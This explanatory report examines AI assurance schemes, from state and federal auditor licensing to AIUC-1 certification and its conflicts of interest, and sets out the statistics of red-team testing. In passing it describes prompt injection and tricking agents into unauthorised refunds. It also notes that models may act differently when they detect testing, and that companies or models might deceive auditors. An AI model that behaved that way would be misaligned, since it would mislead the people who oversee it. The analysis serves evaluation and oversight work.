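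According to the Assembly committee's summary, the Illinois auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and can see all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must name the people involved, explain the method and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report and judge the auditor's work, but only after the developer has chosen the auditor. The public gets a high-level summary of the findings, which may leave out the details needed to judge the auditor's competence.

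These audits are also narrower than they may sound. The developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could confirm that the developer followed it without finding that it was good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar weakness.

Virginia has so far chosen only to study whether a scheme is feasible, and has not decided who would judge assessors. In its letter against SB 813, TechNet also mentioned a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and a proposal for IVOs in Ohio. TechNet did not explain how either state would choose its assessors, or whether Connecticut's pilot had become law.

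### Federal licences for IVOs

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require audits and have the government assess the auditors. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Congress had not passed it by early December.

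Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its safety framework was adequate, which goes further than checking that the developer followed its own plan.

The Center would also receive audit results, whereas California's agency will mostly see descriptions of methods. If one IVO found no problems at a company where another had found several, the Center could ask why. But compulsory audits would guarantee demand for licensed IVOs, and developers would still have a reason to prefer a lenient one, much as under the first version of SB 813. The Center would need to use the audit results to catch IVOs that were lenient to attract clients.

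OpenAI, whose models such IVOs would assess, also prefers a national system. Lehane (2026) announced the company's support for both Californian laws in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on the day Newsom signed them, when the legislature had already passed them. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Complying with one set of rules would be cheaper for OpenAI than complying with fifty. His point about security is still fair, because an IVO with access to an unreleased model would be an attractive target for thieves. California can suspend an IVO for lapses in cybersecurity, but someone may already have stolen the model by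 then.

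## Private AI assurance schemes: who writes, tests, certifies and profits

California has not yet designated its first IVO, but an AI vendor can already buy a private certificate for its agent. AIUC-1, a scheme designed for AI agents, belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up (not the Australian AIUC Global). AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for agents that pass.

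*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, wants AIUC-1 to become for agents what SOC 2 is for online software. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's security controls, and business customers often ask for one before they buy.

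### From scope to certificate

The vendor first chooses which agent to certify. Schellman, an American audit firm that assesses vendors for the scheme, says in its guide *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, and which tools and data connections to include. A vendor could therefore certify a version of its agent that only answers questions, and sell a retailer one that also issues refunds.

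The July 2026 edition of the standard has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some are optional, and not every requirement applies to every agent. Anyone can read them in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

The most relevant requirement for the furniture retailer's agent is to stop it from taking unauthorised actions, such as AIUC's own example of an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that it keeps a record of what it did. Outside testers would then try to make it break those limits. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so an agent might pass even if nobody at the shop approves large refunds.

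The requirements do not set a maximum failure rate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with two of AIUC's founders, Kvist said much of the standard is about disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer accept different risks. That is reasonable, but it means the manager needs the report behind the certificate to find out how often the agent gave in during testing.

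AIUC's staff next compare the agent with the standard to look for gaps. According to Schellman, they then help the vendor close them, which can involve new policies or software changes. After that, AIUC attacks the agent. Its tests include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, and attempts to extract private data or provoke harmful answers. Kvist said AIUC bases its tests on a database of real incidents and research findings. One of the incidents involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy.

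An outside auditor reviews the vendor's evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the evidence includes the code, configuration and logs of the product in use, so a well-written policy alone should not be enough. AIUC then reviews the material, makes the final decision and issues the certificate.

Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks. Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, estimates roughly four to ten weeks in its guide, *AIUC-1 Certification*. The developer pays, and when the podcast's host suggested a price in the five or six figures, Kvist said the range was broadly correct.

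The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. This regular testing is the scheme's clearest advantage over a certificate based on an annual audit. A vendor could still replace the agent's underlying model the day after a test. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that banks reassess an AI system after significant changes to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. The manager could ask whether the vendor has made any such change since the last test.

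What happens when a certified agent fails a retest is less clear. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC has not published a procedure for repairs or a grace period. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits if vendors worry about failing. But if AIUC lets a failing agent keep its certificate for six months during repairs, a customer who relies on the certificate is worse off than one who never saw it.

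### Could an agent fail?

Recraft, an image-generation company that holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says the process "isn't a rubber stamp." Praise from a company that paid for its certificate is weak evidence, but the test results offer some support. Kvist said the first round of testing often finds many weaknesses, with up to 25% of certain attacks succeeding. After repairs, that rate often falls by 90%.

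Suppose dishonest customers try to trick the retailer's agent 1,000 times a year, and each success costs the retailer a £600 sofa. If 25% succeed, the retailer loses £150,000. A 90% reduction brings the success rate down to 2.5% and the loss to £15,000. If the vendor would not have made the repairs without certification, then certification saves the retailer £135,000 a year, even if AIUC never refuses anyone.

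The lower figure may be too optimistic, because real attackers change their methods. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, mentioned a research paper in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist answered that AIUC tests in several rounds and adds new attacks each quarter. When asked how AIUC knows when to stop, he said it was a judgement call that ultimately depends on how much assurance people will pay for. This is probably true of most security testing, but it means that the thoroughness of a test depends partly on the budget of the company being tested.

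Neither the 25% nor the 90% comes from a published dataset, and Kvist presented them as results that AIUC can often achieve. A list of applicants that gave up or failed would be better evidence that applicants can be refused certification.

### What UiPath's certificate covers

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, received its certificate in March 2026. The certified products include UiPath's Agents, an AI assistant called Autopilot, and IXP, which extracts information from documents. UiPath says outside evaluators tested them in more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios".

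Schellman audited UiPath's policies, safeguards and technical controls. The tests covered costly hallucinations, agents that exceed their authority, data leaks, prompt injection and content that could embarrass a customer, according to UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*. UiPath calls the testers "third-party evaluators", but AIUC, the scheme owner, conducts the scheme's technical evaluations, so the testers were presumably independent of UiPath but not of AIUC.

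If the testers divided the 2,000 scenarios evenly among the three products, each product faced about 700. The total does not show how many scenarios the products failed, how serious the failures were or how varied the attacks were. Mindgard says the scheme's test library contains many versions of the same attack, such as one typed by the user, one hidden in a document and one in another language. The manager would learn little about whether the agent leaks addresses from 700 scenarios that all ask for a refund.

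UiPath's customers also use its software to build their own agents, and a certificate for the platform does not automatically cover those agents. ElevenLabs, a certified company that sells voice agents, says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification. One of its customers went through the process separately for an agent that answers questions about property, which took four weeks.

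The same problem arises if the retailer buys a finished agent and connects it to its own payment system. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured the system properly. Kvist said in the podcast that AIUC was experimenting with certificates for individual deployments. Such a certificate may be worth the money for a large bank, but a furniture shop will probably have to run some tests itself.

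Schellman had also certified UiPath under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. In UiPath's press release, Schellman's chief executive praised the company for "setting a meaningful benchmark for the industry". An auditor that helps advertise its client's success would find it awkward to announce the next year that the client had failed, though the praise does not show that the audit was lenient.

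### Accreditation by the scheme owner

Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first "accredited" auditor for AIUC-1, although the text below the headline uses "authorized". Sensiba describes its accreditation as provisional. AIUC granted both accreditations.

AIUC accredits auditors for a standard that it wrote, and no outside body appears to assess how it does this. Zeltser concludes that the scheme's status as a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. UKAS also accredits certifiers, but it did not write ISO/IEC 42001, does not test or insure the certifiers' clients, and must show accreditation bodies from other countries that it does its job properly.

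AIUC has a reason to choose its auditors carefully, because a careless one could devalue every certificate. But an auditor that often found serious problems would delay certificates that AIUC wants to issue. An accreditation body with no income from the certificates would have less reason to mind the delays. It is also unclear whether AIUC observes audits, as UKAS does.

An auditor may hold national accreditation for other work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises BSI's audits for AIUC-1 and lists the company's three ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations among the reasons to choose it. Those accreditations are good evidence that BSI knows how to run an audit, but they do not cover its AIUC-1 work. If the vendor writes "certified by an accredited auditor" beside its agent, the manager should ask who accredited the auditor and for which standard. AIUC issues the certificate, whichever firm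 did the audit.

### One company in several roles

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, thinks AIUC-1's most important weakness is its combination of roles. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argued that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC writes the standard and earns more if the requirements are easy enough for many vendors to meet. Some of the companies it certifies also help with the standard. ElevenLabs, for example, holds a certificate and is a "Technical Contributor". It makes sense to consult companies that build agents because they know how agents fail, but they also know which requirements would be expensive for them.

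Combining advice with testing is more troubling. AIUC's staff help the vendor repair its agent, then test the repairs and decide whether to issue the certificate. If they recommended a filter that does not work, a strict test would expose their mistake. The rules for accredited certifiers of management systems forbid this combination. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. That protects the independence of Schellman's audit, but not of AIUC's tests, which distinguish AIUC-1 from a management certificate.

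AIUC also charges the certification fee every year, so if it refuses a vendor it can lose several years of income and the chance to arrange insurance. The auditor has a similar reason to be lenient because the vendor chooses it. Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged confidence in SOC 2, where audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC could limit this by withdrawing accreditation from auditors that are too lenient.

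Trade mark law would not prevent any of this. Britain bars the owner of a certification mark from trading in the goods it certifies, but that ban would not obviously apply to AIUC, because it sells tests and insurance, not AI agents.

Having one company do so much has practical advantages. If an insured agent fails in a new way, AIUC can add the failure to its tests and change the standard within months, while an international committee might take years. AIUC's January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, which were spreading quickly. The company is also fairly open about its position. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". A buyer who knows about a conflict can allow for it, though disclosure does not make the tests stricter.

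### The insurance argument

Private AI certifiers are usually compared to credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate those bonds, and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. Many highly rated bonds turned out to be bad. When Labenz raised this in the podcast, Kvist replied that the agencies had only their reputations at stake, whereas AIUC has "skin in the game" because it also provides insurance, so accidents caused by unsafe agents it certified would cost it money.

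Kvist often compares AIUC with UL in its early days. Around 1900, electricity was causing house fires, and insurers funded a laboratory to test electrical products. The insurers had to pay for the fires, so they wanted strict tests. Vendors pay for AIUC's certification, and the strength of the comparison depends on who pays for accidents involving the certified products.

AIUC mostly does not bear the losses on the policies itself. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in the podcast that it would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay the claims. They also pay AIUC an amount tied to their profit on the policies, so AIUC earns much less, or nothing, after large losses. Mindgard likewise reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and earns commission. Mindgard also names Beazley, a large insurer, as one of AIUC's partners,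 but gives no source for this.

A made-up example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose 50 vendors each pay AIUC $80,000 a year for certification, or $4 million in total. Twenty of them also buy insurance for $50,000 each, and the insurer gives AIUC a fifth of the $1 million in premiums if there are few claims. Then one certified agent causes a covered loss of $5 million.

| | Insurer | AIUC |
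|---|---|---|
| Income in a good year | $800,000 from premiums, after paying AIUC | $4 million from certification and $200,000 from insurance |
| After the $5 million loss | A loss of $4 million | $4 million from certification |

AIUC's income falls by about a twentieth in this example, so the founders' reply is true but weak. The real figures may be quite different. Kvist told Goldman that he expects insurance for AI agents to be a $500 billion market by 2030, and if AIUC earned most of its money from insurance, it would have much more to lose from a bad certificate.

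The reply is stronger when applied to the insurers, who do stand to lose large sums. Kvist said that if losses were large, the insurers would stop working with AIUC, and it would go out of business. Insurers can demand test results that a furniture retailer would never see, and they employ people who can tell when a risk looks badly priced. Their willingness to insure certified agents is therefore some evidence in favour of AIUC's tests, provided they are risking significant amounts of their own money.

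An insurer needs to know how risky an agent is, but does not need it to be safe, because a careless vendor can be a profitable customer if it pays a high enough premium. Two certified agents could have very different premiums, so the manager might learn more from the price of the policy than from the certificate.

Insurers also have little financial reason to worry about harm that the policy excludes or that exceeds its limit. If the policy covered mistaken refunds but not leaked addresses, it would give the insurer no reason to press for better privacy tests. A certified vendor that buys no insurance cannot cause an insured loss, although an accident might still hurt AIUC's reputation.

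Pricing the policies is difficult too. Dattani said insurers can use the results of AIUC's attacks in place of the historical losses they normally rely on. A test can show that 2.5% of attacks succeed, but the insurer also has to estimate how many attacks will occur and what each success will cost. If dishonest customers share a successful trick online, attempts against the retailer could rise from 1,000 to 20,000 in a week. Insurers may need several years of claims to learn whether AIUC's tests predict real losses.

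In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company to use an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement quotes Kvist as saying that "leading insurers" are confident in the certification, but it does not name them or give the policy's limits and exclusions.

The manager would need to know whether the vendor's policy would pay the retailer's losses or only protect the vendor if the retailer sues, because ordinary business insurance may not help. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes insurers' growing reluctance to cover AI.

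### Other private schemes

UL Solutions offers certification of AI products under UL 3115, its own set of requirements. UL has tested products for more than a century and is recognised by OSHA, but that recognition is not evidence that it can judge a language model.

UL's published terms for keeping a certificate seem stricter than AIUC's. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications, describes a UL certificate that lasts three years, with annual visits. UL can suspend it without notice if the product changes or no longer complies, and the manufacturer must remove the mark if UL withdraws the certificate. If UL 3115 works the same way, its certificate lasts longer than AIUC's and has less frequent scheduled checks, but the consequences of failure are clearer.

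Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, offers an AI Trust Mark for products that use AI. Like UL, Nemko made its name by testing electrical products, and it both owns the mark and decides who gets it. Its experience with electrical products doesn't show how it assessed an AI system, so the manager would need to see the requirements and find out whether Nemko attacked the system or mainly reviewed the manufacturer's documents.

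A non-profit scheme owner has no shareholders, but it may still depend on fees. ForHumanity, an American charity, writes rules for auditing AI systems and provides for separate certification bodies. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) covers audits of a company's senior management and oversight bodies, training on subjects such as automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily), and the accreditation, licensing and professional ethics of auditors. People may share the manual, but not for commercial purposes or in altered form, so ForHumanity keeps some control over who builds a business on it.

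IEEE, another non-profit, authorises individual assessors for its CertifAIEd scheme. Like AIUC, it vouches for its own assessors. IEEE's *Certificate of Recognition* for one assessor is valid for two years, and the expiry date gives IEEE a regular occasion to reconsider its assessors. Being a charity or a professional association removes the pressure to make a profit, but it does not ensure that an outsider checks the assessors.

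| | AIUC-1 | UL 3115 | Nemko AI Trust Mark | ForHumanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the standard public? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | The audit manual is |
| Product tests or paperwork? | Both | Certifies products; the balance is unclear | Unclear | Includes management and oversight; product tests unclear |
| Who decides? | AIUC | UL | Nemko | A certification body |
| Who pays? | The developer | Normally the manufacturer | Normally the manufacturer | Unclear |
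| Who accredits the assessors? | AIUC | Unclear for AI | Unclear for AI | The manual has rules for accreditation and licensing |
| Public list of holders? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Withdrawals? | No published procedure for failed retests, according to Mindgard | UL can suspend certificates; number unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last two rows should worry a buyer most. AIUC's "public registry" lists the standard's requirements and controls, not the companies that hold certificates. Without a database like CertCheck, the manager may have to ask the scheme owner whether a certificate is genuine.

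Withdrawals are even harder to discover, because neither the vendor nor the scheme owner has much reason to advertise them. An AIUC-1 certificate issued in March could have lapsed after a failed test in June, and the badge might still be on the vendor's website in December. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, and to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. The society requirements do allow a vendor to "implement or document" its safeguards against misuse. But the safety requirements also include outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope answers every three months, so the manager can reasonably expect the vendor to have recent results to show her.

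## What being competent to certify AI safety would require

Suppose the firm with the 2,000 test conversations asks a government agency to recognise it as competent to certify that customer-service agents are safe. California's agency will face applications like this once it has written its criteria for IVOs. To say yes with good reason, an official would have to find six things:

- The firm has defined the property it certifies clearly enough for an agent to lack it.
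- Its test usually exposes agents that lack the property.
- It gets enough access to the agent to run the test properly.
- Its staff have the necessary skills.
- They are independent of the company that wants the badge.
- The firm has a rule for what happens to a certificate when the agent changes.

Other professions have had rules on independence for decades, and AI assessors can copy many of them. The test and the rule about changes are harder to design, because an AI agent can give different answers to the same question, and its developer can replace the model inside it overnight.

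### A property that an agent can lack

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, criticises AI standards for telling companies how to organise their decisions but not whether to aim for safety, efficiency or profit. The group wanted governments to settle this, because standards bodies lack the authority to decide what society expects of AI.

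An assessor can avoid much of that debate by choosing a narrower property, such as "grants no refund outside the shop's written policy". Even then, the assessor has to decide what counts as a failure. For example, the agent might promise a refund that the payment system then blocks, or turn down a customer who was entitled to one.

What a certifier counts as a failure can change which model looks better. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three ways: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. Ignoring gibberish would therefore favour GPT-OSS, while counting only harmful answers would favour Gemma.

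The field has no agreed set of definitions. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance. The interviewees wanted common standards but knew of none that everyone accepted. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little work or an enormous amount.

### A test that would catch a bad agent

A good test is one that weak agents usually fail and sound agents usually pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why the first half is not enough. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.)

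Suppose half of all customer-service agents have a serious weakness, and two teams offer to test the retailer's agent for it. In Kaur's illustrative figures, each team's attack succeeds against 90% of weak agents, so both teams could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate. The first team's attack also succeeds against 10% of sound agents. If it fails against the retailer's agent, the chance that the agent is weak drops from 50% to 10%. The second team's attack succeeds against 85% of sound agents, perhaps because the team counts trivial slips. If that attack fails, the chance drops only to 40%.

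For a harm that appears once in 1,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that one attempt by the first team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list. So an assessor with skilled attackers may learn more in a week than one with a huge set of prompts.

An official could test this skill directly by planting faults in ten of 20 AI agents, giving all 20 to the applicant, and checking which ones the applicant rejects. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but the official would still learn more from this test than from an account of the applicant's history.

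Tests for common harms are already good enough to support some claims. A model that causes a harm in 1% of trials has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without causing it, and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, exceeds that number with 520 prompts. But Kaur compared eight sets of tests and found them far too small for rare, catastrophic harms. Even 100,000 harmless answers would be weak evidence that a model causes a harm less than about once in 70,000 prompts.

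### One correct answer and reliable behaviour

A vendor can demonstrate an agent that handles every request correctly once, but the retailer needs it to do so every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group differ only in details such as names, order or layout.

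The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%. Repetition alone explains much of this drop, since a model that is right 99% of the time has only an 85% chance of being right 16 times in a row.

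The stricter measure also separates models that look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when the models had to be consistent.

Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. An assessor therefore needs to repeat questions and also vary them. Repeating a conversation can reveal an agent that is right only most of the time, but an agent that consistently fails one kind of question will pass until somebody asks that kind. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle, though the models almost always solved the other three versions. A certifier that tested only those three would have missed the problem.

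The 86% is not an estimate of how often a refund agent would succeed, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one model had failed. More than half of the questions also include an image, and mistakes about images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On the groups of questions without images, the nine best models' scores still ranged from 83% to 97%, so mistakes about images do not explain all the errors.

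### What 2,000 clean conversations prove

Even if the agent grants no unauthorised refund in the testing firm's 2,000 conversations, it may have a fault that did not appear. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how common that fault could be.

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, its chance of passing all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which an agent would pass them all only 5% of the time, the assessor sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of an agent that passes every trial.

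For 2,000 conversations, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. An agent with that failure rate would be expected to fail about 1,500 times in a million conversations. If each failure gave away a £600 sofa, the retailer would lose £900,000.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million conversations at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 700 | 0.43% | 4,300 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
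| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The second row shows roughly what UiPath's customers could conclude from its AIUC-1 certificate if each of its three certified products had passed about 700 scenarios without a failure, but UiPath has not said that they did.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. A vendor that wanted to promise no more than ten failures in a million would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 2,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.24%.

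The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conversations the agent will have in use. The trials aren't independent if the firm wrote 100 attacks and reworded each one 20 times. In the worst case, the rewordings add nothing and the bound is 3/100, or 30,000 failures in a million. Kelly and colleagues found that a model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so the real bound probably lies between 3/100 and the figure that assumes independence. The firm should explain how much its test conversations differ.

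Dishonest customers cause a bigger problem because they don't choose their words at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 makes the agent hand over money. A test of 2,000 random phrasings has an 82% chance of missing it. Once customers share that phrasing online, the failure rate among their conversations may be close to 100%. The 0.15% bound was correct for random phrasings, but it doesn't apply to people who are copying a successful trick.

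Conditions can also change without an attacker. The shop may rewrite its refund policy, start selling in Germany, or connect the agent to a new payment system, and the old trials then no longer match the conversations the agent has. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Access and AVERI's four assurance levels

An assessor that can read an agent's instructions, inspect its permissions and switch off its filters can look for weaknesses directly, instead of having to infer them from the agent's answers in a chat.

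The most detailed proposal on access comes from AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage founded it after leading policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, which would show how much an auditor had verified and how much it had taken on trust.

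| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor gets | What confidence it supports | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
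| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | The company ran the tests it describes and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | The conclusions about the whole company are very likely true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
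| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | The conclusions hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors would typically report that they spent three weeks with a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could add that they had repeated the company's own tests and got the same results. They would also confirm that the model they examined was the one customers were using, which an AAL-1 auditor largely takes on trust.

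In January the proposal's supporters considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 with enough investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. Officials should therefore refuse any application received in 2026 to certify that an AI developer is not hiding a dangerous model, however good the applicant's staff are.

The levels suit large developers better than the furniture retailer's vendor. If the vendor rents its model from another company, it cannot give an assessor access to that model's internals. This may not matter much for a claim about refunds, because the access an assessor needs depends on what it wants to certify. The assessor can learn a good deal from the agent's instructions and records, and above all from whether the payment system enforces a limit when the model makes a mistake.

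Companies also worry about leaks. One answer is a secure computing environment where an auditor can test a model without copying it, and the developer cannot see the tests. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the software group OpenMined have tried this, but according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems that customers do not use.

### Who does the testing

The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. Few people have all three, so an official would have to judge a team, including whether its lawyer and engineer can understand each other.

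Experience with one kind of AI may not carry over to another. Methods for checking older systems, such as those that score job applicants, are fairly well established, but methods for checking systems that write text have not kept up with the technology. One interviewee described the practices for evaluating agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for other text-generating models. A firm that has tested chatbots very well might therefore have little relevant experience for testing an agent that can issue refunds.

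Diplomas are not yet much help in judging an auditor's competence. Research for the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and rarely practical, and that newcomers have no clear route into the work. The exercise with planted faults would give an official better evidence than CVs.

The rules on independence are easier to write than to follow. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares directly in the companies they audit, and want developers to promise not to train models on an auditor's private tests. They note that auditors in other fields often cap each client at 10% or 15% of their total fees. There are so few leading AI developers that an auditor specialising in them could hardly stay below that cap, so AI may need a looser cap or a different way of paying auditors.

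*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds a regular review of whether different certifiers reach consistent conclusions, a check that works whatever the auditors' motives. The official could send the same agent to two firms. If one reported 12 unauthorised refunds and the other none, she would know that at least one of them had a problem, even if their lists of financial interests showed no conflicts.

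### When the agent changes

A certificate can last longer than the model it describes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in businesses, warns that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and may update a hosted model without listing the changes. The vendor of a certified agent may not know that the agent has changed.

A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models with different amounts of "thinking", the working a model does before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon was fully consistent on 80.5% of the groups of questions with high thinking effort, but on only 63.1% with low effort. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, the figure fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Less thinking generally costs less, so a vendor might lower the setting to save money and still truthfully say the agent uses the certified model.

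A competent assessor would list the conditions its certificate covers, including the model, settings, tools and filters. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should lose its status automatically when an important condition changes. They concede that experts have not agreed on which changes are important enough. If even a corrected spelling mistake triggered a new assessment, vendors would stop making small corrections or stop getting certified.

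*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) offers a workable starting point. Each agent's profile has an expiry date and a list of events that void it, such as the removal of a critical control, a new type of action with more serious consequences, or a change to the model that could alter the behaviour the assessor tested. Connecting the retailer's agent to the payment system would clearly be one of these events, because it would let the agent pay refunds instead of only discussing them.

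Someone must also decide whether an event on the list has happened. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the approach of DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. Under that approach, a change voids the approval unless the applicant can show that the change does not affect the certified results. This is sensible for AI badges too, because the vendor knows what it changed and the certifier often does not.

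Showing that an update is harmless doesn't always require repeating the whole assessment. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a method in which the developer declares in advance what an update should affect, then runs the old and new versions on the same traffic. If the update is meant to improve how an agent handles product exchanges, any decision that changes in a conversation about something else counts as "leakage". If 2,000 randomly chosen conversations show no leakage, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the leakage rate.

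The comparison takes little work because nobody has to label the correct answers, but without those labels it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. An accidental fix to an old refund error would count as leakage, but a new error in handling exchanges would not, so the assessor still has to test exchanges separately.

### Is it too early to certify?

Many people who work on AI assurance think certification could do harm at this stage. The UK government worries that a certificate for a bias audit could wrongly imply agreement among experts. That concern applies at least as much to a shield marked "safe", because buyers would reasonably assume that experts know what a safe agent is and how to recognise one.

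Some of the practitioners in *Going pro?* feared that poor standards would turn assurance into a symbolic exercise. Several pointed to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates how often a tool selects people from different groups but does not have to check whether those people are suitable, so a tool that chose applicants at random could do very well in the audit. Other practitioners thought the law was still useful because it got companies used to outside audits.

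Kaur is more optimistic. Tests can already support precise claims about common failures, and an assessor can calculate in advance how many trials a claim needs. Kaur compares AI with medicine, where early regulators treated small trials without visible harm as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, they kept relying on trials but required them to be large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group also thought that useful certification could begin with existing tools, despite its complaint about missing objectives.

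The sceptics' main objection does not apply to narrow claims, because experts can agree that version 4 granted no unauthorised refund in 2,000 varied conversations in June without agreeing on what safety means. But a narrow claim can be true and still concern the wrong thing, as the New York example shows. An agent that refused every refund would pass the refund test but anger honest customers. Vendors will also prefer to certify whatever their agents already do well, so someone else should choose which properties to certify.

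An official could solve part of this problem by recognising assessors for one property at a time, much as OSHA recognises laboratories for particular test standards. The testing firm might qualify to test for unauthorised refunds this year, and for leaks of customers' addresses once it had shown that it could find planted leaks. No assessor would qualify to certify "AI safety" as a whole.

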